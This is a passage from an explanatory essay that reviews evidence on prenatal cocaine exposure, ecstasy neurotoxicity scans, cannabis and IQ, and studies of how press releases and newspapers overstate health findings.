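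A systematic review published in June 2026, *Long-term effects following prenatal cocaine exposure*, gives that caution some support. Miazzi, Cestonaro and colleagues collected 26 studies with follow-up ranging from infancy to age 25. They found that exposure was associated with slower growth, more behaviour problems and deficits in particular skills, including language and visual reasoning. They describe the effects as generally modest and conclude that some biological vulnerabilities may persist.

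The most informative of these studies followed children from a county hospital in Cleveland. *Infant Behaviors, Prenatal Cocaine Exposure, and Adult Intelligence* (Singer, Albert and colleagues, 2024) analysed data on 196 exposed and 188 unexposed children. Examiners tested them repeatedly without knowing who had been exposed, and at age 21 the researchers still had data on 81% of the surviving participants. The table gives average scores for perceptual reasoning, the ability to solve visual puzzles, except at age four, when the researchers used a similar non-verbal IQ score.

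| Age | Exposed | Not exposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 3.7 |
| 21 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 3.9 |

The gap neither closed nor widened much over 17 years, so it is persistent, whatever caused it. It is also small compared with the variation within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed 21-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen unexposed one about two times in five.

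Overall IQ at 21 averaged 83.7 in the exposed group and 87.3 in the comparison group. An average of 50 in the exposed group would have meant a gap of 37 points, about ten times the actual gap. The comparison group was itself almost 13 points below the national norm, a much larger difference than the one associated with cocaine. But small average differences can accompany differences that matter in people's lives. In the exposed group, 75% finished high school, compared with 86% in the comparison group.

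The Cleveland data also show that a newborn's behaviour barely predicts adult intelligence. Singer and colleagues examined many of the babies for neurological and behavioural abnormalities at about one month. Having an abnormality then had almost no correlation (0.03) with perceptual reasoning at 21. Head size at birth was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.24, and statistically it accounted for part of the link between cocaine and later reasoning. Chasnoff's team had found a difference in behaviour but none in head size, so their 1985 result, even if correct, gave little basis for predicting an adult's IQ.

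### Was it the cocaine?

Poverty probably helps explain why both Cleveland groups scored below the norm. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap between them, because 98% of the mothers received public assistance. The two groups' home ratings at age four were almost identical, and the exposed children had slightly less lead in their blood.

Other drugs are harder to rule out as an explanation. During pregnancy, the mothers who used cocaine averaged 11.6 cigarettes a day and 9.6 alcoholic drinks a week, compared with 4.1 cigarettes and 1.4 drinks among the other mothers. Singer and colleagues still found an association between cocaine and perceptual reasoning after adjusting for tobacco, alcohol and marijuana. But the adjustment was only as good as the measurements, which depended partly on what the women remembered and were willing to report. For the differences in overall IQ and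 graduation, Miazzi and colleagues list an adjustment for sex but not for the mothers' drinking or smoking.

Other cohorts give more reason to doubt the prediction. In one, the biological mother's vocabulary and the home environment predicted IQ at age seven, but after researchers accounted for both, cocaine exposure did not. In another, exposure to violence predicted aggression at ages 8 to 11, but cocaine exposure did not.

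Differences in who raised the children also complicate the comparison. At age four, 45% of the exposed Cleveland children no longer lived with their mothers, compared with 5% of the others. Those in foster or adoptive homes had IQs similar to the unexposed children's. By 21, the 32 who had gone to live with non-relatives before age four had better vocabularies and graduation rates than other exposed participants. A good home may well have helped them, but nobody assigned children to homes at random, and healthier babies may have been easier to place. In a study of 100 one-year-olds that excluded the use of other drugs, unexposed infants did better in adoptive homes than with their birth parents, but exposed infants did not. But with 25 infants in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a benefit.

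The 2026 review does not resolve these disagreements. Judging by authors and sample sizes, about ten of its 26 papers appear to come from the Cleveland cohort, so the review does not cover 26 independent groups of children. Hurt is not the lead author of any of the 26. Miazzi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a set of words that included "long-term" and "effects", which could miss studies described in other terms. They counted anything beyond the newborn period as long-term, including results at 12 months. They did not pool the results because the studies differed too much, and they note that none established causation.

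To focus on more recent cohorts with better measures of exposure, the review excluded everything published before 2000, which removed 36 of the 153 papers screened. But publication date is a poor guide to when researchers recruited the children. The Cleveland babies, for example, were born in the mid-1990s. The rule also removed early findings on both sides of the dispute, including Chasnoff's original study and his two-year follow-up.

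The evidence fits a small lasting effect of cocaine on some children, though it might also fit a small effect of everything that accompanied the drug. The forecasts of the 1980s overstated the harm and were more certain than anyone could have been at the time. They also presented lasting damage as inevitable, but three-quarters of the exposed Cleveland participants finished high school. Doctors were right to worry about cocaine in pregnancy and to call for longer studies. Chasnoff's paper has held up better than what he said on television, because it claimed only that cocaine appeared to affect pregnancy and newborn behaviour.

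### What the label did to mothers and children

By the late 1980s, according to Retro Report, prosecutors were using Chasnoff's findings to justify charging pregnant cocaine users as child abusers, drug dealers and killers. Chasnoff says this stunned and then angered him. City Limits reports that Regina McKnight, a South Carolina woman, was sentenced to 12 years for murder in 2001 after her stillborn baby tested positive for a cocaine derivative. According to the magazine, no medical evidence showed that cocaine was even the most likely cause of death.

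South Carolina also had a policy of secretly testing pregnant women who sought prenatal care and arresting those who tested positive, until it lost in the US Supreme Court in March 2001. Almost all the women arrested were black. Lynn Paltrow, a lawyer who fought the policy, argued that it probably kept women away from care. If so, a policy meant to protect babies made it harder to prevent premature birth, which City Limits describes as more dangerous to them than cocaine. Elsewhere, too, doctors and clinics were more likely to report black women and women on welfare to the authorities than white or middle-class women who used drugs as much, according to a study that Mayes and colleagues cite.

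Many children also lost their homes. Foster care grew sharply in the late 1980s, and parents' drug use was a leading reason. Some people who wanted to remove children did not rely on the idea of brain damage. *Crack Babies* (1989), by the child-welfare writer Douglas Besharov in the Washington Post, argued that the greatest danger was the mother herself. Neglect by an addicted parent can justify removing a child whether or not cocaine harmed the child in the womb. But the claim of permanent damage made it harder to find new families for these children, because prospective parents had learned to fear them.

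Frank tested how the label affects adults' judgement. According to City Limits, she asked professionals to pick out the "crack babies" from a group of infants, and they could not. In another study, students watched videotapes of two healthy toddlers and interpreted normal behaviour as pathological when they believed the children were crack babies. These experiments support part of Mayes and colleagues' argument. They show that a label can, within minutes, distort how an adult sees a child, but they did not measure how much it changes the child's life. The Cleveland examiners did not know who had been exposed, so the label cannot have biased their scoring, but it may have affected how teachers and relatives treated the children over the years.

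In at least one family, the "crack baby" label may have helped to hide abuse. In October 2003, New Jersey authorities removed four starving boys from their adoptive parents. The oldest was 19 and weighed 45 pounds. Social workers had visited the family 38 times in two years. City Limits reports that the parents had apparently deflected suspicion by blaming the boys' condition on their birth mothers' crack use, and that the boys began gaining weight rapidly after they were removed.

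## What became of the claims that ecstasy and cannabis cause permanent brain damage?

The forecasts about "crack babies" relied on how newborns behaved. When US officials began to warn about ecstasy (MDMA, a stimulant popular at all-night dance parties) a decade later, they had brain scans. The scans showed a real difference between heavy users and other people, but not whether the drug had destroyed nerve endings or how long the difference would last. The best-known claim about cannabis is based on much longer follow-up, and the main dispute is whether cannabis caused the observed decline.

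### What the scans measured

Some nerve cells communicate by releasing serotonin, a chemical that affects mood and memory. They take it back up through a protein on their surface called the serotonin transporter. Researchers estimate how many transporters a living person has by injecting a radioactive tracer that binds to the transporters and measuring the radiation with a PET (positron emission tomography) scanner.

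In *Positron emission tomographic evidence of toxic effect of MDMA ("Ecstasy")* (1998), McCann, Szabo and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 heavy ecstasy users and 15 people who had never taken the drug. The users had taken it 228 times on average, usually almost four tablets' worth in a day, and reported at least three weeks without any psychoactive drug. Their brains bound less of the radioactive tracer used in the scans than those of the non-users (P = 0.011).

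A scan can show that serotonin transporter binding is low, but not why. Vegting, Reneman and Booij (2016), in *The effects of ecstasy on neurotransmitter systems*, list four possible reasons: the drug may have destroyed the nerve endings that carried the transporters, intact cells may have made fewer transporters, those cells may have drawn transporters in from the surface, or serotonin released by the drug may be reducing binding, though that is unlikely weeks after the last dose. No PET tracer detects dying serotonin cells directly. Puerta and Aguirre (2011), in *Methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA, 'Ecstasy')*, note that MDMA suppresses the transporter's gene for a long time, which would leave a living cell with fewer transporters, but that this does not rule out degeneration as well.

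McCann and colleagues had reasons to suspect damage. Animals given MDMA lose several markers of serotonin nerve endings at once, and in baboons, low binding on scans had matched a loss of nerve endings in the brain tissue. How far this applies to people depends partly on dose. Researchers typically gave monkeys 5 mg per kilogram of body weight twice a day for four days, whereas people usually take 1 to 3 mg per kilogram. The users in the 1998 study took doses closer to the monkeys'. Their usual daily dose was 386 mg, or about 5.5 mg per kilogram for someone weighing 70 kg.

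The paper states that the data "do not allow conclusions about reversibility or permanence". The users had last taken ecstasy between 3 and 147 weeks earlier, and those who had stopped longer ago did not have more transporters (r = −0.09). But with only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.46, so substantial recovery remains possible.

The evidence that heavier use did more harm was also weaker than it looked. The paper reports a correlation of −0.50 between lifetime use and transporter binding, but its plot includes the non-users, plotted at zero use. The published P value of 0.005 is consistent with a calculation using all 29 people. Among the 14 users alone, a correlation of that size would have a P value of about 0.07. Part of the apparent dose effect therefore reflects the difference between users and non-users.

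### "Plain Brain/Brain After Ecstasy"

The Lancet's *Press Release for MDMA Neurotoxicity Study* (1998) cautiously described changes that "may result from brain damage", but Murray (1998) wrote in The Times of London that scientists had "proved" that frequent use causes brain damage and had hard evidence that ecstasy "destroys brain cells". Even the animal research did not support the claim that ecstasy destroys brain cells. According to Puerta and Aguirre, rats and monkeys given the drug lose the endings of their serotonin cells, but the cell bodies survive.

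The US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), which had helped pay for the study, was hardly more careful than The Times. In its account, NIDA called the scans "the first direct evidence" that chronic use "causes brain damage in people", captioned the dark areas as damage, and described the loss of transporters as "lasting". It waited until the end to quote George Ricaurte, who led the research, saying that monkeys still had damage after seven years but that "we don't know just yet" about people. A companion study had found worse memory in users who had been off the drug for at least two weeks, which one of the researchers called a "persistent memory impairment". Testing after two weeks can show a residual effect, but it provides very little evidence about whether the effect persists.

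NIDA then put the scans on postcards and left them in racks at thousands of shopping malls, clubs and restaurants. One brain was orange and yellow, and the other, from an ecstasy user, was largely black and blue. Alan Leshner, NIDA's director, wanted the cards to put young people off the drug and said that the picture "really lets you see the effects". Salon's *The drug war's Tweedledee* (2000) reported that users and non-users had overlapped a great deal, so many pairs of scans would have looked much more alike. McCann told the magazine, "Certainly, they picked an image that was dramatic." Neither the researchers nor the official who designed the cards knew which user's brain it was.

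The colours also misled people about the kind of effect the scans showed. Black on such a scan means little tracer, but Mark Kleiman, a drug-policy researcher, complained that it looked like a hole in the brain. In December 2003, the New York Times likewise noted in *Research on Ecstasy Is Clouded by Errors* that the cards implied shrunken brains with holes in them, although the study had nothing to do with holes.

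By then NIDA had removed current references to the 1998 study from its website. Its new director, Nora Volkow, described the study's methods as "not optimal". In an undated letter posted there, she wrote that conclusive evidence of neurotoxicity in humans "has not yet been established", which contradicts what NIDA had told the public a few years earlier. She still warned that MDMA was not benign. That warning is defensible without the postcard, since she based it on the animal research and on cognitive deficits in some heavy users.

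Printed postcards could remain in circulation after the web page was deleted. The National Library of Medicine has a similar card in its collection and states in the catalogue entry that the card "demonstrates the damage to serotonin sites caused by drug use". NIDA also kept using brain images to get attention. *The Neurobiology of Ecstasy (MDMA)* (2007), a set of NIDA teaching slides, opens with images of monkey brain slices and advises presenters to begin with "something interesting or provocative".

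### The wrong drug

In September 2002, Ricaurte, McCann and colleagues reported a more alarming result in *Science*: a single night's worth of ecstasy severely damaged nerve cells that use dopamine, the messenger that runs short in Parkinson's disease. According to Psychiatric News, they had given five squirrel monkeys up to three injections, three hours apart, to imitate drug use at a party. One monkey died within hours. Two weeks later the researchers examined the brains of three others and found heavy losses, which they then also found in baboons. They warned that users might develop parkinsonism (tremor, stiffness and slow movement), some of them as young adults. Other teams had given the drug to primates without harming the dopamine cells. Ricaurte's group attributed the difference to those teams' more widely spaced doses.

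Leshner by then ran the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. The association's press release quoted him comparing ecstasy use to "playing Russian roulette with your brain function". The New York Times wrote that the amount some users take in one night "may cause permanent brain damage".

A year later, the researchers retracted the paper. They said their supplier had mixed up two labels, so the animals had received methamphetamine, as Psychiatric News' *Johns Hopkins Scientists Retract Ecstasy Findings* (2003) reported. The retraction covered all but one of the treated animals.

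The two studies went wrong in different ways. The *Science* paper was mistaken because its data came from another drug and could not support any conclusion about ecstasy and dopamine, however cautiously worded. McCann and colleagues' 1998 measurements were real, and later studies mostly found the same, but calling low binding proven brain damage overstated them. There is no procedure for retracting a postcard as there is for a mistaken journal paper. A study can also be both mistaken and overstated. Even if the monkeys had received MDMA, examining their brains after two weeks could not have shown that any damage was permanent.

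The retraction did not show that ecstasy was safe. The evidence that it harms serotonin nerve endings in animals came from many earlier studies, and Ricaurte's laboratory said the mix-up had not affected its previous findings on MDMA.

### Who heard about the retraction

Barnett and Doblin, in *Dissemination of Erroneous Research Findings and Subsequent Retraction in High-Circulation Newspapers*, searched the archives of 50 large American newspapers. Twenty-six had covered the original article and 20 had covered its retraction, but only 14 of those 26 covered both. In those 14 papers, stories about the article averaged 550 words and stories about the retraction averaged 386.

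Doblin works for the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, which sponsors trials of MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, so he had an interest in publicising the error. Anyone can check the counts, but the interpretation is open to question. Newspapers that had run the original story reported the retraction 54% of the time, compared with 25% (6 of 24) for those that had not, yet Barnett and Doblin stress that coverage of the retraction was especially poor among the first group. The overall drop, from 26 newspapers reporting the original story to 20 reporting the retraction, could also be due to chance (P = 0.24 on an exact test of their figures).

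Still, 12 large newspapers reported the finding and, as far as the archives show, never reported that it was false. Barnett and Doblin describe the 20 retraction stories as balanced, and all of them explained the mix-up. But only seven mentioned the earlier research on serotonin, so many readers could have concluded that the whole case against ecstasy had collapsed. It probably did not help that the publisher announced the retraction late on a Friday afternoon.

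### Do the transporters come back?

Vegting and colleagues found reduced transporter binding in 14 of 16 human studies, mostly of heavy users. Three of the reviewed teams, led by Reneman, Buchert and Selvaraj, also scanned former ecstasy users and found levels close to normal. The animal results are less reassuring. Scheffel and colleagues scanned a baboon 13 months after dosing, and Yeh, Kuo and colleagues scanned monkeys after more than five years (*Preliminary Results on the Long-Term Effects of Dextromethorphan on MDMA-Mediated Serotonergic Deficiency*, 2022). The human and baboon figures in the table come from Vegting and colleagues' review, and the 4% is calculated from their percentages.

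| Study | Subjects | Time since last dose | Transporter binding compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reneman | 16 former users | Over a year | 3% lower in the cortex (9% lower in current users) |
| Buchert | 29 former users | Over 20 weeks | About 4% lower in the midbrain (28% lower in current users) |
| Selvaraj | 12 former users | Over a year | No significant difference |
| Scheffel | One baboon | 13 months | About double in the midbrain, 62–78% lower in three areas of cortex |
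| Yeh and colleagues | Three monkeys | 66 months | About 11% lower on average |

The human studies suggest recovery, but most compare former users with other people, and those who quit may have had less to recover from. Buchert's team partly avoided this problem by scanning the same people repeatedly, and found that binding rose over time. Selvaraj's finding of no difference is weak evidence on its own because the study included only 12 former users and 19 people who had never taken drugs. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, roughly the size of the deficit Reneman found in current users, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

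Reneman's findings appear in two papers that share participants, so neither independently confirms the other. The later paper, *Effects of dose, sex, and long-term abstention from use on toxic effects*, by Reneman, Booij and colleagues, found a significant deficit in women who had taken more than 50 ecstasy tablets, but not in men or lighter users. Other teams disagree about whether women are more vulnerable.

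Recovery may also differ between parts of the brain. In a Danish study by Erritzoe and colleagues, users who had abstained longer had higher binding in several deep structures but not in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The baboon showed the same pattern. A plausible reason is that serotonin cells sit in the brainstem and have to regrow their longest fibres to reach the cortex. However, the former users in Reneman's study had almost normal levels in the cortex.

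Yeh and colleagues' monkey study does not settle whether the damage is permanent. The paper reports lower binding in every region at 60 and 66 months, but its sections disagree about where the deficits were significant. The abstract names the striatum and thalamus and describes the midbrain and frontal cortex as similar to those of the controls, while the results section lists the frontal cortex, occipital cortex, hippocampus, midbrain and amygdala. The paper also reports that the occipital cortex had returned to normal by 66 months, but then names it among the regions still showing toxicity. With three treated monkeys and four controls, the safest reading is that some deficit lasted more than five years, though it is uncertain which regions were affected. Ricaurte's group had earlier reported abnormal serotonin fibres in monkeys after seven years. The treated monkeys in Yeh's study also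 had about 6.6% more grey matter in several regions, whereas the postcard showed a shrunken brain.

Reassuring claims can also go further than these data support. In a summary box, Vegting and colleagues write that binding recovers after 40 to 200 days. But the 200 days is an estimate for one deep region in the Danish study, which found no link between binding and time since last use in the neocortex. Their text also describes a baboon whose cortex was still depleted long after day 40. Two of the review's three authors had worked on the Reneman studies that it cites as evidence of recovery.

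Reneman's former users had almost normal transporter levels but did about as badly as current users on a test of remembering words, so a normal scan does not mean normal memory. The surviving cells may have sprouted new endings without restoring the old connections, or the memory problems may have had another cause. Halpern and colleagues studied ecstasy users with little exposure to other drugs and found few signs of cognitive impairment.

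Nobody had scanned these former users before they first took ecstasy. De Win and colleagues partly addressed this by following young people who had not yet tried the drug and comparing 59 who started with 56 who did not. Transporter binding did not differ significantly between the groups. Because the typical starter took only two tablets, the study offers some reassurance about trying ecstasy, but almost none about heavy use, such as taking it 200 times.

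### An IQ decline in New Zealand

For cannabis, the strongest claim of lasting harm came from a study that had early measurements, which the ecstasy research lacked. *Persistent cannabis users show neuropsychological decline from childhood to midlife* (Meier, Caspi and colleagues, 2012) used data on 1,037 people born in Dunedin in 1972 and 1973. Researchers had tested their IQ several times up to age 13 and again at 38, and had interviewed them regularly about cannabis from age 18. Those who were dependent on cannabis at three or more interviews had lost about six IQ points on average. Those who had become dependent as teenagers and remained dependent lost about eight, and cutting down or stopping for a year or more did not fully restore their scores.

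That is good evidence of a persistent difference, though not of a permanent one. It concerns a small minority, as only 38 people were dependent at three or more interviews. The results provide little evidence about someone who smoked occasionally at university.

The economist Ole Rogeberg replied in 2013 that social class could produce the same pattern. Poorer children were more likely to become heavy users, and if school temporarily raises their IQ, their scores will drift down after they leave. The Dunedin team answered that the decline was just as large among participants from middle-class families. This weakens Rogeberg's explanation but doesn't rule out every other difference between heavy users and their classmates as a cause.

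Twins offer a stricter comparison because they share a home and some or all of their genes. Jackson, Isen and colleagues (2016) followed more than 3,000 American twins from childhood to their late teens. Cannabis users' scores fell on some tests, but not significantly more than those of their twins who had never used it. In 2018, Meier's own team reported that British twins who used cannabis as teenagers already had lower IQs before they started, and showed little sign of decline by 18.

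These results contradict the Dunedin study less directly than they seem to. The twins were about 20 at most when the studies ended, so few could have had exposure comparable to two decades of dependence. At 45, long-term users in Dunedin were still about 5.5 points below their childhood scores. They also had a smaller hippocampus, a structure important for memory, but its size did not explain their cognitive deficits. A Danish study of 5,162 men found slightly less cognitive decline between about 20 and 64 in those who had ever used cannabis, but very few of them had been heavy users. It remains plausible that prolonged, heavy use starting in adolescence is harmful, but the evidence does not show the same for cannabis users in general.

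### What happens when people stop

*Association of Cannabis With Cognitive Functioning in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Scott, Slomiak and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 studies that compared frequent or heavy users with other young people. Overall, users did slightly worse on cognitive tests, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.25), which would be just under four points on an IQ scale. In studies that required more than 72 hours of abstinence before testing, the difference was d = −0.08, or about one point.

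Much of the usual deficit may therefore be a residual effect of recent use. But the 95% confidence interval for the longer-abstinence studies runs from −0.22 to 0.07, which does not rule out a lasting deficit of three points. The comparison is also between different studies, and those with strict abstinence rules may have recruited less dependent users.

Randomly assigning users to abstain guards against pre-existing differences between those who stop and those who don't. Schuster and colleagues (2018) assigned 88 cannabis users aged 16 to 25 either to stop for a month, with payments for clean urine tests, or to carry on. Those who stopped did better at learning words, with most of the improvement in the first week, but their attention did not improve.

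A larger randomised trial, published in December 2025 with 120 adolescent users in the analysis, did not find that benefit. Memory and attention did not differ between those who stopped and those who continued. Those who stopped did better on one measure of reaction time, and the report's references to cognitive "recovery" are based on that result. If researchers make five independent comparisons where no true difference exists, at least one will reach statistical significance about 23% of the time. The difference in reaction time may be real, but it needs replication, and it would not show that memory had recovered.

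The lack of a difference in memory and attention is not evidence of permanent damage either. These users may have had no deficit to recover from, a month or so may have been too short for recovery, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. With 60 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would have only about a 28% chance of detecting full recovery from a deficit of d = 0.25. Adjusting for starting scores would improve that chance. Even a much larger trial of this kind would not settle the Dunedin result, because it would study teenagers who had used cannabis for a few years, while the eight-point decline appeared in people who had been dependent on and off for 20 years.

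## How often are health findings overstated, where does it start, and why?

The crack-baby forecasts and the ecstasy postcards became well known because they went so far beyond the evidence, so they are no guide to how often findings are overstated. To estimate that, researchers have to collect press releases without regard to their accuracy and judge them all by the same rule. Several teams have done this, mostly with university releases. They counted overstated causal claims, advice and conclusions drawn from animal studies, but none counted claims about how long an effect lasts.

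### Rates in university press releases

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They called a release exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. If a paper reports that drinking wine "is associated with" more cancer, a release that says wine "might increase" the risk ranks higher on the scale, and a story that says it "increases" the risk ranks higher still. They also looked for advice more direct than the paper's, and for results in animals, cells or computer simulations that the release presented as results about people.

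Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), a team that included Sumner, repeated the work in a paper with the same main title. They sampled 348 press releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and two people coded every item. In *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), a separate Dutch team, Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), examined 129 press releases from 2015 and 185 news stories.

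| | Sumner and colleagues, UK, 2011 | Bratton and colleagues, UK, 2014–15 | Schat and colleagues, Netherlands, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with a stronger causal claim than the paper | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| News stories with one, if the release had one | 81% | 82% | 92% |
| News stories with one, if the release did not | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| Releases with more direct advice than the paper | 40% | 51% | 7% |
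| News stories with it, if the release had it | 58% | 49% | – |
| News stories with it, if the release did not | 17% | 60% | – |
| Releases that apply non-human results to people | 36% | 21% | – |
| News stories that do so, if the release did | 86% | 72% | – |
| News stories that do so, if the release did not | 10% | 9% | – |

The Dutch figures for causal claims also include other exaggerated conclusions, and the figure for advice covers only explicit advice. Each British percentage is a share of the relevant cases, not of all the releases. In the 2011 sample, the 33% is of 182 releases about observational studies, the 40% is of 213 cases in which the paper, the release or a news story gave advice, and the 36% is of 105 releases about non-human research.

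The results for causal claims are the most consistent, but some of the wording changes counted as exaggeration may not matter to readers. Bratton and colleagues report that people in a later experiment did not reliably distinguish "associated with" from "linked to" or "might increase". When researchers reanalysed the 2011 data without counting changes between these phrases, they found less exaggeration, but news stories still closely followed the press releases.

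The figures for advice are much less trustworthy. In the replication, news stories gave exaggerated advice slightly less often when the press release also did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect a problem with their definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add that people should not eat too much of it. The coders would have to count that warning as exaggeration because it was not in the paper.

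Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2009), in *Press Releases by Academic Medical Centers*, instead had coders judge whether each of 200 releases from 20 American medical centres overstated the importance of the research. The coders decided that 29% did, including 41% of the releases about animal or laboratory studies and 18% of those about people. Columbia Journalism Review's *To Report or Repeat?* (2009) objected to how the researchers reached their conclusion, and pointed out that press releases exist to attract reporters' interest. Omissions are easier to check than judgements of importance. Nearly a quarter of the releases about original human research left out the number of participants. Thirty-three releases described studies whose main outcome was a marker standing in for a disease, and only eight of them warned readers about this limitation.

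The most recent count, published in July 2026, concerns chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, gave two points for words such as "cause" and "reduces", one for words such as "linked" and "suggests", and none for words such as "associated". They averaged the points in each of 61 press releases and in the abstract of the paper it announced. The release scored higher than the abstract in 39 of the 61 pairs, and the average score was 0.96 for releases and 0.74 for abstracts.

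Those averages suggest that the releases tend to use stronger wording, but the scores are a weak guide to any one release. Scoring by a list of words ignores context, so "does not cause" gets as many points as "causes". In the pair with the largest gap, the release contained only one word from the list, while the abstract contained two. Eagle and Sherry also define "severe spin" as a gap at least 1.5 standard deviations above the sample average, so a few releases could get that label even if all of them were fairly careful. In 15 of the 59 pairs in their table, the release scored lower than the abstract.

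These counts don't show how often a short-lived effect is reported as "permanent damage". Sumner and colleagues recorded duration among the basic facts about each study, but they had no category for releases that presented an effect measured on one day as lasting. A release that used "associated with", gave no advice and clearly stated that the animals were mice could still describe the damage as permanent without counting as exaggerated on any of their three measures. This error may be rarer than the ones they counted, because many studies don't involve an effect that could fade, or more common, because a writer can make it just by leaving out when the effect was measured.

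### Where the stronger claim first appears

Most of the exaggerated stories in the 2011 sample followed an exaggerated press release. The share was about 70% for causal claims, 75% for advice and 85% for non-human research, by a rough calculation from the published percentages. For causal claims, 81% of news stories exaggerated when the release had done so and 18% when it had not, so exaggeration was about four and a half times as likely. Sumner and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread as 20 times as likely. The odds ratio is larger because it divides the odds of exaggeration in the first group (81 to 19) by the odds in the second (18 to 82).

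Sumner and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so a journalist who never saw the press release could make the same mistake as the press officer. Sumner and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, because other research shows that journalists get most of their science news from press releases. Leiden University announced the Dutch results in 2018 under the headline *Exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release*, which is fair if it means that the exaggeration first appears in the release. But the study did not test whether a more careful release would have led to a more careful story.

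In *Copy-paste of journalistieke verdieping?*, Kroon and Schafraad (2013) found that Dutch university press releases with stronger "news factors", the features that make a story newsworthy, were more likely to get into the news, but that journalists were less likely to rework them into stories of their own. If exaggeration makes a release seem more newsworthy, journalists may check exaggerated releases less than accurate ones.

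Overstatement often starts in the paper itself, before the press release. Sumner and colleagues compared press releases with the papers they described, so a release that repeated a paper's exaggeration counted as accurate. They cite an earlier study of 70 press releases and 41 news stories about randomised trials, which looked for "spin", wording that makes results seem better than they are. Only four news stories contained spin that the abstract lacked. In the ChatGPT essay study, the researchers themselves used the phrase "cognitive debt" in the subtitle.

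Scientists also influence the releases. All 20 of the American centres told Woloshin and colleagues that researchers routinely requested releases and were asked to approve them. Almost every release quoted one of the investigators, and the coders judged that 26% of these quotations overstated the importance of the work. One researcher who had studied skin cancer in mice spoke of a possible drug "without significant side effects", though nobody had tested a treatment in people. Sumner and colleagues conclude that scientists bear most of the responsibility. In their preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists were willing to say that their own press releases were exaggerated.

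Journalists also exaggerated causal claims in about one in six stories when the British press releases had not. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (2025) found a similar increase outside medicine. It compared papers with the press releases and news about them, and found that speculation and promises were much less common in the papers.

### Ten findings about ADHD

A journalist can report a paper accurately and still mislead readers if the finding later turns out to be wrong. In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) identified the ten studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that newspapers covered most in the 1990s, then searched for related studies published up to 2011. Later work refuted three of the findings and greatly weakened four. Nobody had properly retested the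 eighth, but Gonon and colleagues thought it unlikely to be true. Only two held up, and neither came from the first study of its question.

The finding that got the most coverage came from brain scans of six adults with ADHD and 30 people without it. The scans measured the dopamine transporter, a protein much like the serotonin transporter in the ecstasy studies, and suggested that people with ADHD had 70% more of it in one brain region. Thirty-seven newspaper articles covered the result, and a Boston Globe headline presented scans as a possible test for the disorder. Eleven later studies and a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of studies) found no clear difference. Newspapers covered only one of those studies, in three articles, none of which mentioned that it contradicted the original claim.

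Two of the weakened findings show the opposite error, in which people take a benefit at one age or after one year to be a lasting one. A large American trial randomly assigned 579 children to medication, behavioural therapy, both, or ordinary care for 14 months. Children on carefully managed medication improved more than those who received only behavioural therapy or ordinary care, and the Cincinnati Post's headline was "Medicine best help for ADD". But by 22 months after the trial ended, the advantage of medication had disappeared, even though children were still taking it. In the other study, teenagers who had taken medication for ADHD were about four times less likely to develop drug or alcohol problems, but in 2008 the same research group found no effect in either direction by young adulthood.

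Newspapers published 223 articles about the ten studies and 57 about the 67 related studies. Most of those 57 concerned two topics, sugar and later drug use. Thirty-six articles covered research related to the nine findings that later studies had questioned. Only one, in the Washington Post, reported that the original finding had weakened. It said that three years after the large trial began, children in all four groups had improved by the same amount.

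The ecstasy retraction got much more coverage, with 20 of 50 large newspapers reporting it. This may be because a journal announces a retraction on a particular day, whereas the ADHD findings mostly lost support over several years as other teams failed to repeat them, which is harder to turn into a news story. Gonon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Newspapers preferred prominent journals. The studies that made the news had appeared in journals with an average impact factor of 17.1, compared with 6.4 for those that did not. (The impact factor measures how often other researchers cite a journal's articles.) First studies of a question tend to appear in prominent journals and the follow-ups in lesser ones, so a newspaper that relies on prestige will mostly report claims that nobody has checked yet. But prestige does not explain all the coverage, because the 1999 paper that found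 protection against later drug use made the news, while the 2008 paper that found no effect did not, even though it appeared in a more prominent journal.

Gonon and colleagues studied ten papers about one disorder, from a decade when people still got much of their news from print. They judged for themselves which findings had survived, using meta-analyses where they could. The proportion of false findings could be quite different in other fields. Their paper's title refers to "most biomedical findings", which is broader than their evidence.

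### Why first results tend to shrink

A "positive" result here is one that shows an effect, good or bad, so a study that finds brain damage is positive and a study that finds none is negative. There is good evidence that positive results are easier to publish. James Lind Library's *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* describes surveys, going back to 1959, that found implausibly high proportions of statistically significant results in journals. Later surveys of authors and peer reviewers found that authors were less likely to submit negative results and reviewers were less likely to recommend them.

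Selection starts before publication. *Positive-Outcome Bias and Other Limitations in the Outcome of Research Abstracts Submitted* followed 492 abstracts that researchers sent to an American conference on emergency medicine in 1991. The organisers accepted 179, so a preference for positive results could have greatly affected which studies were presented. In 1989 the physician Gideon Koren and his colleagues reported such a preference among conference abstracts about cocaine in pregnancy. The early alarm about "crack babies" may therefore have drawn on a lopsided sample of the research.

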